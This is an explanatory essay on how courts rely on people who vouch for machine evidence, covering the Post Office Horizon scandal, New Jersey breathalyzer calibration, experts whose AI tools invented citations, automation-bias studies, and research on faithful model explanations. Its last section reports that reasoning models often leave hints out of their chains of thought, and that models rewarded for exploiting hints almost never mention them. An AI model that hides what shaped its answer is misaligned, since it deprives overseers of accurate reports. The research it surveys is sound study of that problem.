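Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting, because she had hidden shortfalls she could not explain, but denied taking the money. Her expert, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan, suggested several ways Horizon might have gone wrong. At her trial in October 2010, the Post Office called Gareth Jenkins to respond. He was a senior Fujitsu engineer who knew the system far better than McLachlan could. Jenkins discussed one known bug and did not think it explained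 her losses. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

The jury did not hear about a bug that Jenkins had described in a note shortly before the trial. The bug could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen while leaving it in the central accounts. Staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office worried that news of it would help subpostmasters who were disputing Horizon's figures in court. The bug was in a new version of Horizon that arrived after Misra had lost her branch, so it did not cause her shortfall. But it was good evidence that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the subpostmaster noticing, which her defense needed to establish.

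Unlike Mosher, Jenkins did not own the product, and no large personal reward depended on the verdict. He was a salaried engineer at Fujitsu, whose valuable contract with the prosecutor, the Post Office, included supplying data and witness statements for prosecutions. In 2024, he told the public inquiry into the scandal that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. Duncan Atkinson, a barrister who examined sample prosecutions for the inquiry, also criticized how the Post Office's lawyers had instructed Jenkins. An expert in an English court must volunteer information that damages the side that called them, which an engineer who thinks of himself as answering a customer's questions may never do.

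In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that handled Post Office prosecutions, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert and that it should not call him again. Jenkins had told Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, about bugs that he had left out of his statements to courts. The Post Office stopped using him and had lawyers review some old cases, but Misra did not hear of Clarke's advice until the Post Office disclosed it during the appeals in November 2020, years after she had finished her sentence.

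The truth came out in court after more than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Money from a litigation funder let them pay for an expert and fight for Fujitsu's records. The log of known errors, which the Post Office had called "a red herring", became central to the trial. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust" and that bugs in it could and did cause shortfalls. Jenkins did not testify, although Post Office witnesses had relied on information from him. The Post Office said it had feared the trial would become an investigation of his role in the criminal cases.

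In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including Misra's, which had stood for ten and a half years. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible. An act of Parliament cleared hundreds more people in May 2024.

In July 2025, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report, which dealt mainly with the effects on people and with compensation. He estimated that roughly 1,000 people had been convicted across the United Kingdom, and found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened. He also found that while the Post Office kept insisting that Horizon's data was accurate, some of its employees knew, or should have known, that the original version could make errors. By then, compensation had passed £1 billion, most of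 it from taxpayers, because the government owns the Post Office. Police were investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice but had not charged anybody.

The presumption about computers remained in force after all of this. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on how to change it. The ministry suggested distinguishing evidence that software generates, which might need more proof, from routine digital material such as text messages and breathalyzer readings. Some such distinction is necessary, because prosecutors can hardly prove that every phone was working properly. But breathalyzer readings are a poor example of evidence that courts can safely presume to be sound.

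### State v. Cassidy

New Jersey's Alcotest breath testers need recalibration every six months. A state police officer called a coordinator connects the device to a simulator, a heated jar of water mixed with a known amount of alcohol. Vapor from the jar stands in for a person's breath, and the coordinator adjusts the device to read it correctly.

The method depends on temperature, because a warmer solution gives off more alcohol. The solution should be at 34°C, close to the temperature of exhaled breath. If it is colder, less alcohol reaches the device, and the device is calibrated to read that smaller amount as the labeled concentration, so every later driver's reading will be too high. If the solution is too warm, the readings will be too low. The coordinator had to check the temperature first, using a thermometer whose accuracy was traceable to NIST's standards.

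Sergeant Marc Dennis was one of these coordinators. His signature on the records was supposed to mean that he had done every step. In 2016, prosecutors charged him with skipping the thermometer check on three devices and falsifying the records, which he denied. He had no financial interest in the results, and he could have saved at most a few minutes per device. But nobody could rule out that he had done the same elsewhere, and he had worked on devices in five counties. More than 20,000 people had given breath samples on them, some as early as 2008.

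Nothing on the certificate for a device that Dennis had calibrated would have alerted a driver to a problem. New Jersey's highest court had also decided in *State v. Chun*, the 2008 case in which experts reviewed the Alcotest's code, that prosecutors could use such documents without calling the people who signed them to testify. The US Supreme Court had suggested much the same about maintenance records in *Melendez-Diaz*. People inside the state police discovered the problem.

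Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty to drunk driving solely because of her Alcotest reading. When she learned that Dennis had calibrated the device, she asked to withdraw her plea. New Jersey's highest court had a retired judge, Joseph Lisa, hear evidence on whether the missing step mattered. The state argued that the device's other temperature checks were enough, but Lisa was not persuaded. In November 2018 the court agreed with him and ruled that readings from devices calibrated without the approved thermometer were inadmissible. It threw out the conviction of Cassidy, who had died before the ruling, and ordered the state to notify the others affected.

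Many of those 20,000 people had probably drunk too much to drive, and their readings could have been accurate despite the skipped check. But nobody could measure the temperature of a solution from years earlier, so the state lost accurate results along with any inaccurate ones. Drivers who had lost their licenses could not tell which kind they had received.

### Why the vouching failed

Dennis vouched only for procedure, Jenkins for Horizon's general reliability and for its accounts of a particular branch, and Mosher for nearly everything, including his own qualifications. Their failures also had different causes, although people often describe all such cases as dishonesty.

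Dennis is accused mainly of dishonesty, and dishonesty may also explain Mosher's statements about his career. It explains Horizon less completely. Jenkins withheld facts that the defense needed, but he also seems to have believed that Horizon was basically sound, and it worked correctly for most branches on most days. A sincere witness can be more dangerous than a liar because cross-examination will not shake him. If his confidence comes from years of seeing a system work, he may regard each new bug as a small exception.

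Jenkins said he did not know what an expert witness must disclose, and the police and prosecutors who relayed Cybercheck's results did not know how it produced them. When Summit County prosecutors were deciding whether to use it, they consulted the state's cybercrime investigators, who thought it made sense and wished they had it. Those investigators later signed a $30,000 trial contract, got little from it and did not renew. The Texas prosecutor had heard of Cybercheck because local police used it. Each agency could point to another that seemed to trust the tool. Goldman described the same problem with experts who agree because they have copied one another.

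Dependence on an employer matters most in Jenkins's case. If he had volunteered everything he knew about Horizon's bugs, he would have damaged the case of an important customer of his employer. That could affect his judgment without anyone threatening him. Dennis also worked for an organization that wanted convictions, but there is little sign that this had anything to do with the thermometer. Mosher had no employer to fear, but he depended on sales.

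The three cases have only one cause in common, which is control of the information. Cybercheck threw away its data, Fujitsu had the error logs, and Dennis may have been the only person who knew whether he had used the thermometer. A defendant who suspected a mistake therefore had to get proof of it from the person or company responsible. This also helps to explain why the other causes did so much damage. If Misra's expert had been able to read the logs freely, Jenkins's silence would have mattered much less, whether it came from ignorance or loyalty.

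### What liability could have deterred

We are supposed to be able to trust a signer partly because the signer has something to lose. In theory, the threat works if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain. Dennis should have been easy to deter, because he was risking his career and possibly prison to save a few minutes. If he did skip the check, it was probably because he saw no chance of anyone finding out, so a heavier penalty would have made no difference. A simulator that recorded its own temperature, or a colleague who repeated some of the calibrations without warning, probably would have deterred him.

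To convict Mosher of perjury, a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew a statement was false. His statements about his career are easy to test, and a few calls to Canada were enough to contradict them. His statements about Cybercheck are much harder to test because it kept no records of how it reached a result. The lack of records stopped defendants from checking its reports, and would also make it hard to prove that Mosher had lied about one. The threat of perjury is therefore weaker for claims about the system, which is what the court needs to know about, than for claims about the signer.

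Jenkins could not have feared breaking a duty he did not know he had. The threat of liability might have worked better on the Post Office and its lawyers, who were responsible for instructing him and had Clarke's written advice from 2013. But they had strong reasons to keep quiet, because disclosure could have reopened old convictions and brought large claims for compensation. Although a threat of liability encourages people to take care before a mistake happens, it can also encourage them to conceal one afterwards, and they have more to hide the longer they stay silent.

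The injured person usually cannot sue the witness. The US Supreme Court held in *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983) that police officers who testify are immune from federal civil rights claims for damages, even over perjured testimony. In England, the Supreme Court ended experts' immunity from negligence claims in *Jones v Kaney* (2011), but only for claims by the client who hired them, and Misra had not hired Jenkins. Protecting witnesses makes sense, since few people would testify if every losing party could sue them. But it means that a careless but honest signer risks little beyond embarrassment.

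### Particular people, or the arrangement

A defender of vouching can reply that these were failures of three people and the organizations around them, and that their exposure shows accountability works. The reply has some force, since courts threw out Misra's and Cassidy's convictions, and prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck once a defense lawyer had prepared a proper challenge. Nor is any of the cases a fair test of a qualified expert with a good test record. Cybercheck had no published validation studies, whereas TrueAllele had dozens. Courts presumed that Horizon was reliable. The Alcotest had survived a long court examination, and the fault lay in its maintenance. A judge who insisted on the kind of record the government produced in Anderson's case would have excluded Cybercheck at the outset.

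But the judges in the Mahdi and Black trials did not insist, because nobody asked them to. The rules require the opponent to start the inquiry, and an opponent who sees only a confident witness and a precise number may not realize there is anything to ask. Mahdi argued on appeal that his lawyer should have requested a hearing, but the court rejected this because the other evidence was strong enough. The lawyer's failure therefore had no consequences either.

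Exposing these false assurances also depended heavily on luck. If the police employee in Akron had typed August 2, there would have been one report on Mendoza instead of two that were identical except for their dates, and Malarcik would have had nothing to compare. The subpostmasters needed a funder willing to risk millions of pounds. If Dennis's colleagues had noticed nothing, courts would still be convicting drivers on his certificates. We therefore can't tell from these three cases how many false assurances go undiscovered.

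Accountability was slowest where the institution had the most at stake. The New Jersey authorities took about a year to charge one sergeant and inform the courts, and they could blame him without questioning the device. The Post Office was advised in 2013 that its main technical witness was unreliable. To act fully on that advice, it would have had to question its own accounts and hundreds of prosecutions. For seven years, it kept the advice from the people he had helped to convict. A court that relies on a signer also relies on whoever first learns that the signer was wrong, and that is often the organization with the most to lose by disclosing it.

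## Whether experts who rely on AI notice its mistakes

An honest signer may still fail to notice the software's mistakes. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general, defending a state law restricting political deepfakes, hired the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock to explain the dangers of AI and misinformation. Hancock drafted his declaration with help from GPT-4o and signed it under penalty of perjury. It cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, he normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software but did not do so for this declaration. The federal court excluded his testimony in January 2025.

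Hancock knew the subject, had a reputation to lose and showed no sign of wanting to deceive anyone. If a signer like him can miss an invented article, a court needs some idea of how often signers miss less obvious mistakes. Rulings on experts who used AI show what judges expect of them, and experiments on reviewers give some evidence of whether people can meet those expectations.

### Unchecked reports

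Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* notes that the *Kohls* court faulted Hancock for letting the model's answers replace his own judgment, not for using AI, which the court said could improve legal practice. Another court responded more mildly to a less damaging mistake. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, Anthropic's side used the company's own model, Claude, to format citations in an expert's declaration, and Claude gave a real article the wrong title and authors. The judge struck one paragraph and kept the rest, although the mistake also hurt the expert's credibility.

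In *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a federal court in the Western District of Washington excluded the plaintiff's expert on August 18, 2026 because his report cited articles that an AI tool had invented. Without him, the plaintiff did not have enough evidence for a trial, and the court dismissed her claims. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer had helped prepare the expert reports with two AI tools that the lawyer said she did not understand. The experts apparently had not checked the citations either. The same court had excluded other experts in January on separate procedural grounds, though at least one of their reports also had invented citations.

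In the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, an expert submitted a 172-page valuation that an AI system had written in 72 hours on his instructions. He testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it, and that he had spent longer reading it than the system had spent writing it. He had not looked at its sources. The judge found repeated paragraphs and factual mistakes and excluded the report in 2023, but still let the expert testify because, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz, he had shown that he knew enough about the subject himself.

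These cases probably make mistakes look easier to catch than they usually are. Anyone can search for an article and find that it does not exist, but no search that simple will show that a model chose a slightly wrong comparison or a bad growth rate. An opponent may never think to question those choices.

### Calculations the expert could not explain

*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) involved a calculation rather than a citation. The beneficiary of a trust argued that the trustee, his aunt, should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas much sooner. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds would have earned in an index fund and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures. He could not remember what he had asked Copilot, what sources it had used or how it worked.

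Schopf, a judge in Saratoga County, New York, asked Copilot a version of the question on three court computers. It gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. None matched Ranson's number. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court should hold a Frye hearing before admitting it.

The three answers differ by about 0.3%, which is a weak reason to distrust a tool. A DNA program that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo also gives slightly different ratios on repeated runs, and courts accept it because laboratories have measured the variation. Nobody had measured Copilot's variation, and Ranson's check couldn't be repeated without his prompt. Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The response was that experts should verify them. That was little help in this case because Ranson had relied on Copilot to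 verify his own calculations.

*Weber* is weaker authority on AI than people sometimes suggest, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations on other grounds. Ranson had calculated from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house, and had skipped the standard analysis in his field because it cost too much. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, argues that no special rule for AI was necessary. An expert should disclose the questions he asks a chatbot for the same reason he should let the other side see a spreadsheet he used to calculate returns.

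*Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, depended more directly on what the expert understood. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes how a damages expert valued eight patents with two commercial tools. He could not say how the first, Derwent, calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score, and Derwent had apparently also named the wrong owner for the patents in dispute. He did understand the second, IPlytics, but had given its inputs equal weight without saying why, including the number of inventors, which the judge doubted had much to do with a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony in March 2025. He therefore needed both to know the formula and to defend it as a way of valuing these patents.

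### An opinion that did not need the tool

The expert in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* had decades of practical experience and few formal credentials. He wrote a report on how a manufacturer should attach the head of a maul, a heavy hammer, to its handle. He then asked ChatGPT the same question and was "quite amazed" that its answer matched his. In April 2025, a federal court in New York ruled that he could testify because his opinion came from his experience and he had finished it before he consulted the chatbot.

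The rulings suggest that an expert may use AI if they could reach the opinion without it, or at least defend the opinion without appealing to the tool's authority, though no court has stated the rule in quite these terms. The Ferlito expert could reach the opinion without AI. The Celsius expert could testify about what he knew but could not present a report whose sources he had never opened. Ranson and the patent expert could not independently reach or defend the numbers they had taken from a machine. The Drug and Device Law Blog derives a similar rule from older cases that forbid one expert to "parrot" another. It argues that *Kohls* was right for the wrong reason, and that the court should have asked whose opinion the declaration contained, even if every citation had been real.

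*Kohls* does not fit the rule well, because Hancock could presumably have defended his main points without GPT-4o. The court punished him for carelessness under oath. A rule about what an expert could have done does not establish what the expert did, since someone able to check every line of a report may still sign it after a quick read.

### United States v. Sterlingov

In March 2024, a jury in Washington, D.C. convicted Roman Sterlingov of crimes including a conspiracy to launder money through Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixes customers' bitcoins to hide where they came from. The government's experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, had used Chainalysis's blockchain-tracing program, Reactor, to attribute more than 900,000 bitcoin addresses to Bitcoin Fog.

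Bitcoin's ledger is public, but it does not name the owner of an address. Reactor groups addresses that probably have the same owner. If one payment draws on several addresses, the program treats them as belonging to a single person or business, because separate owners would rarely share their secret keys. It also uses patterns in how a particular service moves money, along with outside information such as leaked data and records from exchanges.

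The defense called Reactor "junk science". An expert from a rival company called its attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such firms, as Fortune (2024) reported. Chainalysis had never compiled an error rate. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), the court instead relied on several other checks:

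- Scholl said that when investigators subpoenaed exchanges, the exchanges' records consistently matched Reactor's attributions.
- A cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.
- Undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog showed that Reactor had identified its addresses correctly, and Scholl confirmed this by tracing the payments by hand.
- Competing software gave similar, though not identical, results.
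- Sterlingov's own pretrial testimony agreed with the program about the links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts.

These checks are better evidence than an expert's general confidence because several of them compare Reactor with facts from another source, but they don't establish an error rate. The 99.9146% figure describes only the addresses that one cooperating defendant reviewed, so we can't infer from it that about 770 of all 900,000 addresses are wrong. The subpoenas could have provided a much better figure if anyone had counted the matches and mismatches. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes a 2023 committee note to Rule 702, under which a judge should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible", as it seems to have been here.

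Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence. He observed that someone with the public ledger, a pencil and hours of work could confirm or challenge the program's results for a particular group of addresses. So in principle, Scholl could defend a result without Reactor. But nobody could do this for 900,000 addresses, and checking the public ledger would not reveal a mistake in outside information.

Sterlingov appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May 2026. It later upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence tying him to the service sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The decision is not necessarily an endorsement of Reactor, because not all of that evidence came from it. At the hearing, the judges had also examined the FBI's analysis of overlapping internet addresses, as Mahasenan (2026) reported in *Bitcoin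 Fog Appeal Challenges Reach of US Crypto Laws*.

### When no human can do the work

A strict version of the rule would exclude much of the evidence that courts now admit. Perlin did not calculate TrueAllele's figure of 11.5 trillion by hand, and no analyst could. Courts accept such numbers because of validation studies, agreement between programs and an expert who can justify the statistical model.

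The rule would also exclude some useful work by language models. In a copyright case in San Francisco, a group of authors offered an expert who had used a language model to help test whether an AI company's system memorizes writers' styles and works. The other side wanted the judge to exclude him. Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026) that the group argued in August 2026 that using a model for testing was no reason to exclude him. A person could read a sample of the passages to check the model's judgments, but could hardly read everything a model can.

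Sampling preserves part of the rule, as hand tracing did for Reactor. It works when a person can recognize a right answer but is too slow to produce thousands of them. When nobody can recognize a right answer in an individual case, the expert can't check a sample and must rely on earlier tests. Draft Rule 707 would permit roughly the same reliance on tests for AI that nobody can explain. A signer who relies on tests is no longer checking the output, so their honesty and skill protect the defendant only insofar as they report the tests accurately and notice when a case falls outside what the tests covered.

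### Whether accountability makes people check

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges did so 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

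In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers tested whether people would do better if they had to answer for their work. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions, their reaction speed or how well they had kept a target in view. A control group did not have to justify anything. Only the students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds.

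That supports vouching, but only where the expert can check the model's output. The students could find the right answer by glancing at a gauge, so they needed only a reason to look. Hancock could also have checked his citations, and a credible threat of embarrassment might well have made him do so. The patent expert had no way to check Derwent's score, so worrying about a mistake would not have helped him find one.

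Telling professional pilots that they were accountable, however, made no significant difference in a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. Pilots who said they already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not randomly assigned the feeling of responsibility, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to report it. Another of the group's studies found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and follow bad advice, so a second person's approval may add less assurance than it appears to.

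Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know. Expert witnesses know beforehand that they may be cross-examined, but their first audience is the side paying them, and they usually know which answer that side prefers.

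### Fingerprint examiners and a ranked list

In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues tested forensic experts during their ordinary work. When police find an unknown fingerprint, a computer searches a database and lists the most similar prints, with the best candidate first. The researchers gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each with 15 candidates, and changed the position of the true match.

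Examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a candidate near the top of the computer's list, sometimes even when the true match was further down. Position also affected how often they missed the true match or called it inconclusive. It did not change the ridges on the prints, so an examiner who judged only the ridges would have been unaffected.

A computer search had also listed French Lee as a candidate before Wiltsey identified Lee's prints. Nothing suggests that the list misled Wiltsey, but he could not have ruled that out from memory, because people generally don't notice this sort of influence. A laboratory could reduce the influence by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores before an examiner sees them. This would probably do more than asking the examiner to swear that they were careful.

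### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical trials most closely match the situation of an expert who consults a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

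Both groups had a chatbot, so the gap partly reflects the good advice that the second group lost in three cases. It therefore does not measure how often doctors followed bad advice. But training had not enabled the doctors to ignore the errors.

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested a task closer to signing off on an AI's work in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before sending it. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors that could have harmed a patient. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The patients were fictional, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual, but they would also have had less time in a busy clinic.

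Experience helps experts notice an AI's mistakes, but even experienced experts often miss them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. An expert's credentials are therefore relevant for a court to check, but they don't ensure that the expert will catch the AI's mistakes.

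An explanation may not help the reviewer notice a model's mistakes either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

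### When review helped

Some reviewers did much better. Call workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the records and found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. These were real decisions, and nobody had warned the workers about the fault. The workers had evidence that did not come from the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

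Specialists who form their own view first may also be hard to mislead. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumor, then showed them an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of bad advice in about 7% of cases, and their overall accuracy improved with the AI.

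This seems to support the *Ferlito* court's interest in which opinion came first. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Writing an opinion first protects experts from the AI's mistakes but makes them slower to correct their own. The *Ferlito* expert might have been less impressed by ChatGPT's reply, and less likely to mention it, if it had disagreed with him.

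### How much a reviewer improves the result

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of the wrong ones (30%) and rejects no good ones. The reviewer then signs 994 outputs, of which 14 are wrong. The error rate falls from 2% to about 1.4%.

In general, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good outputs the reviewer rejects by mistake. The share of signed outputs that are wrong is

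e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table keeps *e* at 2% and changes the reviewer:

| Wrong outputs caught (*c*) | Good outputs rejected (*f*) | Outputs signed | Wrong among them | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 994 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 988 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 896 | 14 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |

Making the signer accountable could raise *c*, as it did for Skitka's students. It could also raise *f*, because someone who fears blame may reject anything that looks unusual. It doesn't change *e* unless the developer is also under pressure. The last row describes a reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad and rejects 30% of each. Even if this reviewer is conscientious, the signed outputs are as unreliable as the unsigned ones. An expert who has no independent way to judge a neural network's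 output is in nearly the same position.

Experts may also catch a smaller share of an AI system's mistakes as the system improves. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same happens with AI output, a reviewer who caught most mistakes in a trial where half the advice was wrong would catch a smaller share from a model that errs once in fifty answers. The answers the reviewer vouches for could still become more accurate overall, but the reviewer would deserve less of the credit.

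### False comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms, examined 41 of these policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they give agencies a false sense of security about flawed tools and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseers.

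Catching 30% of the errors is better than catching none if the agency would have used the same tool anyway. But suppose the agency accepts a cheaper tool that is wrong 5% of the time instead of 2% because a human will review its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and the reviewer catches 15, which leaves 35 errors among 985 signed outputs, or about 3.6%. The agency would have done better with the more accurate tool and no reviewer. A judge who admits a doubtful program because an expert has reviewed its output risks making the same mistake.

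The Allegheny study shows that Green's first claim does not hold everywhere, and his remedy allows for that. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. Courts could ask for similar evidence about a signer. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A laboratory could likewise slip outputs with known errors into an analyst's work, then report how many the analyst caught and how many good outputs the analyst rejected. A jury cannot tell from an oath whether an expert who has only ever agreed with the tool checked it carefully or not at all.

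## Whether a model's own explanation is more reliable than a human's word

An expert's signature does not prove that the expert checked the AI's output, or even could have. A court might therefore prefer an explanation from the AI system itself. Language models will explain any answer on request, and separate tools can produce explanations for models that don't write text. But an explanation is better than the expert's word only if it is true. Researchers have tested this for several years, usually by changing the input and checking whether the explanation accounts for how the output responds.

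### Source code and learned weights

Defendants in the DNA cases asked for source code because it determined what the program did. A reader of FST's code could find the function that silently dropped a locus. A neural network's code only describes how to train the network and how to compute an output from an input. The same code could run an excellent face-matching network or a useless one, depending on the billions of weights set during training. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

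Reading the code might still show that the software crops photographs badly before the network processes them, or that the developer tested a different version. But an expert who wants to know why the network gave a certain answer will learn more by experimenting on the network. The expert can ask it questions with known answers, change one detail of an input at a time, or record its internal activity as it runs.

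Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the experiments on altered inputs. One used a small function, randomNum, which picks a random whole number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma 3 described the range as 2 to 9, and made a mistake of this kind in 26 of 30 attempts. The inputs' names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", which does not affect the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

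Nobody could have learned this from the code that runs Gemma. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2. A defense expert could do something similar with a face-matching network by changing a photograph's lighting or background and checking whether the network still reports a match. The expert would need to run the exact version that produced the evidence, much as Anderson's experts could run TrueAllele. The expert should also trust the measurements more than any written explanation of them. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the explanations their software wrote are partly wrong, so they used only the measured changes to score predictions.

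### Chain of thought

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. But the model also processes the question directly, and the written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

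In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a judge should not take a detailed explanation as a sign of candor. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

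Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models mentioned between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a lawyer who received just the answer would miss most of them.

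These percentages depend heavily on the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's study. The comparable DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Training a model to reason seems to help, but no single figure gives the chance that a particular explanation is honest.

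The newest results suggest that the reliability of a model's explanation depends heavily on what influenced its answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can follow a simple hint silently, but has to write out its work if using the hint takes a calculation it cannot do in one step. They tested only Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually get right. The simple hints put a wrong answer in a label near the question, and the complex ones gave a rule from which the model had to work out the wrong answer.

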